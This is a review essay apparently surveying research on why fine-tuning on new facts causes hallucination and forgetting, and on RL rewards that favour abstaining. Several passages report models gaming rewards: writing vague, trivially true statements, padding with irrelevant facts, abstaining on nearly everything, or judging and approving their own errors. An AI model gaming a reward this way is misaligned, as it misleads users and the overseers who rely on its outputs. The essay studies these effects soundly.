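The researchers first tested what the model knew. They asked each question using ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. If all 170 were wrong, they labelled the fact unknown. For example, the model never placed Benedict in Hubbard County, and answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas instead. They sorted the remaining facts into three grades, according to whether the most likely answer was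 right under every prompt, some prompts or none. The unknown label seems sound, because after fine-tuning on other questions, the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

The researchers then varied the share of unknown facts while keeping the size of the training set fixed. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the facts were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, at which point the model had memorised most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at this peak, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and deleting them hardly changed the result. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

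Training only on unknown facts reduced accuracy more, from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On the questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model was losing facts that were not in the new data.

A simple regression summarises the runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

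where K and U are the shares of the training set that consist of memorised known facts and memorised unknown facts. It accounts for 86% of the variation. For a fully memorised training set, replacing another tenth of the known facts with unknown ones costs about 1.6 points. Nearly half of that cost comes from having fewer known facts to practise on, and the rest from the unknown facts themselves.

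Training only on the best-known facts was also not ideal, giving 40.5% accuracy at the early stopping point, while training on facts that the model got right under only some prompts gave 43.6%. Training on less reliably known facts apparently makes other such facts easier to recall.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Accuracy on attempted questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes. For many uses, the drop in wrong answers is worth the loss of some correct ones, although the experiment covers one model and only short answers.

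### What a model says when it has no answer

The accuracy losses above concern facts the model used to know, but the knowledge-mismatch argument is about questions it could never answer. In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B would answer such questions with the "blind guess" they had predicted.

One test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, to train two models on different training sets. In both sets, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first model's set, but were half B and half C in the second's. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C. The same thing happened with free-text trivia. As the questions became less familiar, a model trained on correct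 answers to everything gave more wrong names, while one trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions said this more often.

Reward models, which are trained to score answers, also learn a default for judging unfamiliar answers. In the test, a reward model tended to accept such answers if all the unfamiliar answers in its training data had been true, and to reject them if they had all been false.

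Kang and colleagues used this to compare two sources of training data for a reward model: answers from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which has the same knowledge as the reward model, and answers from GPT-3.5. Both models answered the same prompts, and an automatic fact-checker labelled their answers. GPT-3.5's answers contained true facts that Llama 2 could not verify, so the reward model trained on them learned to overrate unfamiliar claims. The researchers then used each reward model to train a model with RL to write biographies and plot summaries.

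| Training of the writer | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

This experiment did vary the source of the answers, and answers of the model's own kind worked better. But the answers were used to train a judge, not a model that would imitate them. The model that wrote the best answers also tended to leave out details it might get wrong. Asked about the television show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog called Sam, while the RL model described a series of short films with puppets. The RL model's answer still contains an error, but a much smaller one. Leaving out details doesn't fully explain the improvement, since the RL model stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model.

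### Interference with stored facts

The most detailed recent study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), favours a different explanation from Gekhman's earlier one. It argues that fine-tuning a model on new facts damages its knowledge of similar facts it had already learned. The study counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

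The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, and tested it on other facts it knew well. In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. As it memorised the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. A model trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the drop.

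| Method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| SFT, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, which restricts updates to a low-rank form | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | none given | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, protected the held-out facts because the model learned almost nothing new. This is useful to a developer who only wants to teach a format. In the 7B and 8B models, though, training the whole attention block still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to one of its weight matrices.

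Self-distillation let the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones. The researchers trained on the known facts for one pass, saved a copy of the model as the teacher, and then trained on the full set with the loss

SFT loss + KL(teacher ‖ student).

The second term penalises the student for departing from the teacher's predictions at each token. With it, the drop from the peak was about 2 points instead of 15. The training text is still the outside answers, not the model's own samples, and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. The result is therefore evidence for staying close to the earlier model's predictions, which is one part of the case for self-generated data, and it shows that this can be done without sampling.

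To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model memorised both kinds completely. After it had learned a million facts, held-out accuracy fell by 39 points with the name-like places and by no more than about 4 with the random identifiers.

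They also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by random ones. With 10,000 facts each, the losses were 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two intermediate kinds, and 10.3 for the fully name-like places. The losses were larger for the kinds of names that the original model represented internally more like real cities.

Their theory treats the model's memory as a set of links between a vector for each subject and a vector for each answer. Suppose the model learns that a new subject j has answer a. For an old subject h, the score of any answer y then changes by

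η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, k_j and k_h are the vectors for the two subjects, u_y and u_a are the vectors for the two answers, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan too, because the model represents the two names similarly. Once Greece overtakes Italy, the model has lost the fact.

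The theory predicts that the chance of losing an old fact rises with the sum of its squared overlaps with the new facts. This gives the right order when the number of new facts is fixed, but the formula doesn't work if overlap means the similarity the researchers measured in the model's last layer. Random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so a million of them give a sum of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can give at most 10,000, yet they did more damage. A better measure of overlap might fix this. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative.

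The practical results are better supported. Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B scored about 11 to 12 points lower after ordinary SFT than after training on known facts alone, and 2 to 3 points lower after self-distillation. On facts the models only partly knew, ordinary SFT lowered scores by 18 to 19 points.

Training the 1.5B model only on facts it knew well reduced its accuracy on the most weakly known facts from around 16% to under 5%, whereas ordinary SFT on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Training only on what a model reliably knows may make its weaker knowledge harder to access.

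### Learned guessing or damaged memory

These two explanations mostly account for different errors, though they are often presented as alternatives. A habit of guessing explains why a model names a country for an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't readily explain why the model places Milan in Greece. Interference explains the Milan error, but not why one model guesses about an unfamiliar place and another outputs "I don't know".

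The B-and-C experiment is strong evidence of a learned default for questions the model never could answer, because damage to stored facts would not make a model favour exactly the two letters attached to its unfamiliar training examples. Kaplan and colleagues provide little evidence about such questions, because their measure excludes them. Every target in their factual training data is also a definite answer, so even the model trained on known facts is given no examples of abstaining.

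For facts the model used to know, the comparison between invented names and random identifiers favours interference. Both training sets contain the same number of unknown facts, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar harm. However, a model can easily tell a random identifier from a place name, so it might learn to guess only about identifiers. The intermediate names make this less plausible but don't rule it out. The model's internal representations of real places also moved more with name-like places but not with identifiers, which points to interference too.

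Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm from learning unknown facts spread to unrelated kinds of question. For example, learning where unknown places are made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis. But the estimated effect of memorised unknown facts was −3.0 on unrelated kinds of question, against −8.3 on the kinds used in training. Interference would also do less harm on less related questions, so the finding doesn't separate the two explanations. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their measure combines facts the model has forgotten with facts it still stores but fails to produce.

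In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them through further pretraining and left out the rest. They then fine-tuned the model for three passes, using unknown people for one type of fact and known people for the other three. Accuracy on the type taught with unknown people fell by more than half, even for people the model had already learned about. Accuracy on real-world questions also fell.

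Unknown examples were especially harmful when the training set had no known examples of the same type of fact, even if the unknown examples were few. Harm appeared after only three passes, so early stopping may not always be enough.

While producing these wrong answers, the model gave less weight to the person's name. A penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values reduced the errors, as did putting known facts at the end of the training data. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy approached that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data gave lower accuracy. Accuracy also recovered for types of fact that the final portion didn't cover, which would be hard to explain if training had erased those facts. The model had probably stopped using the name to look up the answer, and a little training on known facts made it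 start doing so again.

Similar wording also spread the problem. When Dang and colleagues trained the model on a reasoning task about unknown people, accuracy on that task fell by 25.6 points. It fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording and by 6 to 7 on variants with different wording. Whether the meaning stayed the same made little difference. Similar wording can't be enough to cause the problem, since the random identifiers in the 2026 experiments appeared in the same question as the invented names and did little harm.

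Overconfident guessing can also arise without a demonstrator or any fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models began making overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data when they began to learn about individuals. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly corrupted the knowledge stored in their feed-forward layers. This result is consistent with the table above, where training those layers alone did as much damage as training the whole model.

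The evidence so far suggests that training a model on new facts disrupts both its storage and its recall of similar facts, and that the labels on unfamiliar questions separately determine whether it guesses or abstains. Self-distillation reduces the disruption but doesn't teach the model to abstain.

### New facts and stronger demonstrators

Training on new facts is different from training on a stronger model's outputs. A stronger model's answer to a coding question may contain no new facts, and new facts can come from a source that isn't a model, such as Wikidata. The experiments also differ in how often they repeated the training data. Gudibande and colleagues trained for a single pass, so the slow memorisation that harmed PaLM 2-S is a doubtful explanation for their models' drop on Natural Questions.

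A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with its own answers and the other with a stronger model's, and then count false answers and abstentions separately for questions the original model could and couldn't answer. None of these experiments did that. FLAME (2024), which compared a model's own answers with answers written from retrieved documents, comes closer.

Kaplan and colleagues ran one test on ordinary imitation data. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and checked 229 facts that the original model knew well. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three passes and then fell to 79.5% after five. The final score was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points (about six questions) below the start, so the harm from real imitation data was small here and came late in training.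 Self-distillation ended at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. On general instruction-following, self-distillation did about as well as ordinary SFT, and attention-only training did slightly worse.

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, used larger models and a stronger teacher. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B on DeepSeek-V3's answers to real users' questions. Their method breaks each answer into claims and gives each sentence a risk score for how poorly supported it is. A sentence that relies on a riskier one inherits its risk. When the model already prefers the target token in a risky claim, an extra loss term lowers the model's confidence in that token.

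The average over three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama. The Qwen3-4B gain is within the range of variation between the method's settings, since two of the four strengths that Xu and colleagues tried on that model scored below ordinary SFT. They also tested NOVA, an earlier method that samples ten answers from the model and keeps the training examples the model seems familiar with, which is close to the remedy that follows from the knowledge-mismatch argument. NOVA raised the factual average slightly for Qwen3-4B and by 1.9 points for Qwen3-8B, but lowered it by 4.3 points for Llama.

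These results don't show that copying DeepSeek-V3 made the models less truthful, because there are no scores for the models before fine-tuning. Two of the three factual tests also supplied five retrieved passages with each question, so they partly measured reading rather than recall.

Evidence from larger models is limited. Dang and colleagues repeated their key experiments on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B and found the same pattern, but they tested no model with 70 billion or more parameters. Fewer of a demonstrator's facts would presumably be new to a larger model, which should reduce the harm, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

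## Experiments that train for accuracy on the model's own answers

Training a model on its own answers instead of outside ones seems to make it slightly more truthful. Much larger gains have come from RL that checks newly sampled answers against reference text or known answers, especially when the model can decline to answer without penalty.

### The same model with and without documents

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on biographies it had written itself, ten for each of 495 people. In a second run, the same model wrote the training biographies with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. They tested both fine-tuned models on biographies of 183 other people using FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

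They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

−ln σ( β · [ ln( p_θ(preferred) / p₀(preferred) ) − ln( p_θ(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] ),

where p₀ is the starting model, p_θ is the model in training, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Minimising it makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

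| Model | FActScore | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no documents | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies with documents preferred to those without | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

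Training on the more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model. Both sets of biographies came from the same parameters, so neither was off-model. But the passages supplied facts the model didn't have, and training on the resulting biographies apparently did the same kind of harm as training on demonstrations from a better-informed writer.

The SFT difference is only 2.2 points, though, and training on the model's own biographies didn't improve on the pretrained model, as theory predicts for unfiltered samples. The DPO difference is much larger, but those runs also differ in how they choose the preferred answer. One ranks answers by accuracy, using the same measure as the final test, while the other always prefers the answer written with documents, regardless of accuracy.

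The full method, applied to Llama-2 70B, replaces only some of the outside answers. The model first sorts 3,200 instructions by whether they need facts. It classes a request for a history of coffee as factual, but not one for a story about a pig going to the moon. For the 1,013 factual instructions, the pretrained model writes the training answers, with five human-written examples in its prompt. The other instructions keep their human answers. DPO then trains the model on some answer pairs chosen for following instructions and others chosen for accuracy, which a separate checker judges using retrieved passages.

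After SFT, the biography score was 49.5 with this mixture and 44.7 with human answers alone. The mixture reduced wrong facts per biography from 26.8 to 19.5 and correct ones from 21.1 to 19.9. It made no difference on FAVA, another set of factual instructions. After DPO, the full method scored 47.9, compared with 42.3 for the standard procedure, and followed instructions about equally well. The pretrained model, given five example biographies, scored higher at 53.1, but its biographies averaged 15.3 correct facts, compared with 25.9 for the full method.

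The full method therefore didn't work by shortening answers in general, though the FLAME model sometimes left out details about obscure people. When asked about the actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a long biography with many errors, and the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

The checker was fairly weak. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors it found, the rank correlation with human annotations was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

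### Models that judge their own claims

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, removed the retrieved passages and relied on the model's own knowledge to judge its answers. For a biography, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes several biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each one into claims and turns each claim into a question with a proposed answer.
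3. The model judges whether each proposed answer is true, and its probability for "true" becomes the claim's score.
4. The average score ranks the biographies, and each of the top few is paired with each of the rest.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

Suppose one biography has three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has two claims that both score 0.8. The second has the higher average, so the model is trained to favor it. If the 0.3 claim was true and one of the 0.8 claims was a popular myth, training has made the model more likely to repeat the myth. Averaging also ignores the number of claims, so a biography with a single safe claim at 0.95 would score higher than both.

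Zhang and colleagues found that the model was overconfident as a judge, so they first trained it to judge answers. They sampled its answers to about 82,000 questions, compared them with reference answers, and trained it to label each answer true or false. The method therefore depends on outside information about what is true, although the biography task needed no labels of its own.

They measured how often Llama 2 7B gave a correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

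| Test | Judge before training | Judge after training |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.3% | 59.0% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 52.8% | 60.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 71.7% | 75.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.8% | 84.7% |

The untrained judge's accuracy was close to chance on misconceptions, where a model is most likely to be confident in something false. Using it to train Llama 2 lowered the share of true written answers on TruthfulQA from 50.4% to 44.5%, while the share rated informative rose from 88.2% to 94.9%. With the trained judge, 55.1% of answers were true. The untrained judge did help the older LLaMA 7B on the same test.

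On biographies, Llama 2's FActScore rose from 40.5 to 42.7 with the untrained judge and to 46.5 with the trained one. LLaMA 7B's rose from 30.7 to 31.3 and 38.3, respectively. Most of the gain came from training the judge. With the trained judge, Llama 2's biographies became longer and contained more correct facts (12.1, up from 8.8), but also more wrong ones (14.4, up from 12.7) despite the higher score. LLaMA 7B's biographies became shorter, as wrong facts fell from 16.9 to 13.5 while correct ones rose from 7.7 to 8.5. The judge's accuracy was measured on exam-style answers, so it may have been different on the biographical claims it ranked.

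A more recent approach takes the judgement from the model's internal activations instead of asking the model for it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers run on those activations, to supply the reward for RL. The trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original, as graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Checking against Wikipedia during RL

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RLFH. The model in training writes an answer, extracts the claims from each sentence, and compares them with passages retrieved from a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The example in the checking prompt also includes the reference answer to the question. Judging is therefore mostly reading comprehension, so the model should be less likely to approve a false claim simply because it has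 learned the same error.

The model labels each claim correct, wrong or unverifiable, with separate labels for hedged claims, and rates its importance from 1 to 5. Each claim's reward is attached to the token where the claim ends. With the settings for Llama 3.1 8B, a sentence containing one claim of importance 4 earns

1.2 · ln 2 + 0.2 ≈ 1.03 if the claim is correct,

1.2 · ln 2 − 2.2 ≈ −1.37 if it is wrong.

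The first term rewards giving information, and the second rewards accurate claims and penalises inaccurate ones. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, writing the sentence raises the expected reward only if the claim has at least a 57% chance of being correct. An unverifiable claim scores about −0.97, so the reward penalises a true claim missing from the retrieved passages almost as heavily as a false one.

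Training on questions from HotpotQA raised the average accuracy of claims across three tests from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's gain came partly from answering fewer requests and writing shorter biographies. The share of biography requests it answered fell from 73% to 59%, and its biographies went from about 44 claims to about 33. Llama's biographies shrank only slightly, and its HotpotQA answers contained more correct facts and fewer wrong ones.

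Judging with the current model instead of a frozen copy of the original made little difference to accuracy. Llama reached 68.6% with the current model as judge and 67.5% with the frozen copy, and Qwen's result was the same with both. Using Qwen to judge Llama's biographies affected their length more than their accuracy. They had fewer than ten claims instead of about 28, and accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

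Wen and colleagues used a separate 72-billion-parameter model to grade the final results, and its grades had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with human annotations. They don't report a similar check for the much smaller models that supplied the rewards. They also warn that a model could approve its own errors, which would be hard for people to detect.

### Rewards for admitting ignorance

The largest reported reductions since then come from rewards that treat "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It samples several answers to each question and scores each against the group's average reward. This encourages abstaining when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and discourages it when more are right.

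They trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from one benchmark and tested it on four, with these average results when the model had no documents to consult:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT on reference answers, with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning, including abstentions | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
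| RL, abstaining scored as a wrong answer | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, abstaining scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

SFT on the model's own reasoning produced far fewer wrong answers than SFT on reference answers, but the two training sets differed in more than their source. The self-generated set included abstentions for questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts, and the reference answers came without reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, SFT on the reference answers reduced accuracy from 83% to 16%, probably because the model had stopped working problems out.

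The two RL runs are a better comparison because both used the model's own samples and differed mainly in the reward for abstaining. One run made the model give wrong answers more often than before training, and the other cut wrong answers by more than half. Training on the model's own answers was therefore not enough to make it truthful.

With retrieved documents, the better reward reduced wrong answers on the CRAG benchmark from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The benefit was smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, whose average error rate across the four tests fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. It still answered about 51% of questions correctly.

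The method needs a good checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on the vast majority of questions. They also tested whether the final results depended on the grader. With three different models as graders, the measured error rate on CRAG was between 18.2% and 20.2%, so the graders agree, though they could share the same mistakes.

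A developer can choose how cautious the model should be. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, replace the −1 with −λ, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or 75% when λ = 3. They found prompting a poor substitute, since the frontier models they tested almost never abstained, even when the prompt specified severe penalties. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining. Moderate values cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

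### Accuracy in longer answers

A long answer can mix true and false claims, which makes it harder to score. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with other ways of training Qwen3-8B on its own answers. In the table, the long-form figure is the share of claims that were wrong, the short-form figure is the share of questions answered wrongly, and AlpacaEval measures general answer quality.

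| Training on Qwen3-8B's own answers | Wrong, long-form | Wrong, short-form | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT on the most accurate of eight | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO, accurate answers preferred | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL for no contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

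SFT on the best of eight answers barely helped, because even the best often contained errors that the model then learned to repeat. RL samples new answers throughout training, so it can penalise the errors the model is still making. In *TruthRL*, too, a single round of DPO was much less effective than RL. Repeating DPO helped for three rounds before results worsened. But new samples don't help accuracy if the reward is for something else. RL for general quality increased the share of wrong claims in long answers.

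The no-contradiction reward shortened biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly by removing false claims, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the model abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not lost the answers it withheld when it could abstain.

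Rewarding the share of supported claims made answers vaguer. The model learned to write broad statements that were trivially true, or to add correct but irrelevant facts, and its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. The no-contradiction reward led to very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak. It also gives full reward to a false claim if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it.

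## Experiments on forgetting and drift

A model usually keeps more of its other abilities if it trains on answers it has just sampled than if it trains on another model's. Sampling the answers once, before training starts, gives much less protection. The best-known explanation, that a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point, fits a small image experiment much better than it fits language models.

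### Learning a new task without losing old ones

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained each copy of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on one of three new tasks: solving maths problems, answering chemistry questions or calling software tools. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, a common RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry, and the researchers kept only those with the correct final answer. They tested all the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, among other things.

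A training method can cause less forgetting simply because the model learns less from it. To control for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best ones at each level of accuracy on the new task. With RL, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly level as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, they fell most steeply in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities at first, but lost them quickly as accuracy on the new task became high.

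The same gap appeared when a robot-control model learned to pick up a can and was tested on whether it could still open and close drawers. A larger model didn't remove the problem. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost old abilities when they learned chemistry by SFT.

These comparisons can't show what protects the RL models, because RL and SFT differ in who writes the answers, when they are written and how the loss uses them.

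### The solution nearest the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that most tasks have many equally good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the starting model. They tested this on a small network that is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on those pictures.

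Suppose the network, when shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. The nearest perfect solution gives each even digit 0.2 and the odd digits no probability. Its KL divergence from the starting network is ln(0.2/0.16), or 0.22. If every image of an even digit is instead labeled 0 in training, a network that learns those labels is also perfect, but its KL divergence is ln(1/0.16), or 1.83. One set of SFT labels in the experiment was built this way, with images of odd digits all labeled 1.

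RL with a pass-or-fail reward in effect repeats two steps. It filters the model's current answers to keep those that pass, which gives the acceptable target nearest to the current model, and then moves the model towards that target. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process ends at the model closest to the starting one among those that always pass, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

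In the digit task, the perfectly accurate labels closest to the original model's outputs can be calculated exactly. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. So in this task the choice of targets explained the forgetting, rather than the SFT loss itself.

The best predictor of forgetting they found was KL(starting model ‖ trained model), averaged over prompts from the new task. In the digit task, a curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The KL divergence in the other order accounted for 93%, and measures of change in weights or activations accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the best measure accounted for 71%. Lambert quotes the 0.96 figure without noting that it comes from the digit task.

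A developer could use this measurement without knowing which old abilities to test, since it needs only prompts from the new task. But an R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remainder to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task would damage old abilities.

### Own answers sampled once or repeatedly

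For language models, the closest thing to the oracle labels is the starting model's own correct answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested these directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: IFEval, where a program can check whether the model followed the instructions; the MMLU exam; or Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target.

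They compared three kinds of training. One was SFT on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Another was SFT on the model's own correct answers, from five attempts at each prompt before training began. The last was GRPO. Forgetting was the average accuracy lost on the tasks a model had not trained on, which also included competition maths and two safety tests. The smaller models lost the following numbers of percentage points, where a negative number is a gain:

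| Model and training task | Own answers, sampled once | 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Scores fell by an average of about 17 points after training on the model's own answers, 21 after training on the larger model's, and less than 1 after GRPO. In half of the cases, the model's own answers caused more forgetting than the larger model's, so having written the answers itself gave the model little reliable protection against it.

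This result is hard to explain with the nearest-solution account, because the model's own correct answers are samples from the nearest perfect target. The oracle result therefore didn't carry over to this setting. One likely reason is that the digit network has only ten possible outputs, so its training labels describe the target well. Five written answers, however, are a tiny part of what a language model might say, and training on them twice probably moves the model towards those particular answers.

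Chen and colleagues then had the current model write new answers at the start of every pass through the prompts, and again kept only the correct ones. They tried this with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, and used the ordinary SFT loss throughout. The models matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting, although they needed more passes. They also rarely saw the same answer twice, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of recent answers from the benefit of avoiding repetition.

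SFT on answers saved from an RL run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains on the new task and slightly more forgetting than RL. These answers are off-policy for the model that later trains on them, so some staleness seems tolerable.

Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a tenth for models training on their own answers. This reduced forgetting, but accuracy on the new task stayed lower even after ten passes through the training data.

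Some of the measured forgetting could be a change in answer format. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Countdown with SFT, its win rate against GPT-4 on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. After RL, it was 42.0%. A model that answered every question as if it were a number puzzle would lose every comparison even if it kept some of its knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, so SFT changed more than the format of the answers.

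### Why one peak or two makes a difference

On the usual account of KL divergence, a model should forget less under SFT than under RL. SFT's forward KL penalises the model for missing any part of the target distribution, while RL's reverse KL lets it concentrate on one part and ignore the rest.

Chen and colleagues used a simple simulation to explain why the opposite happens. They represented old abilities as a bell-shaped peak at −3 on a number line, containing 75% of the probability, and the new task as a smaller peak at 3.5. They trained the model until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

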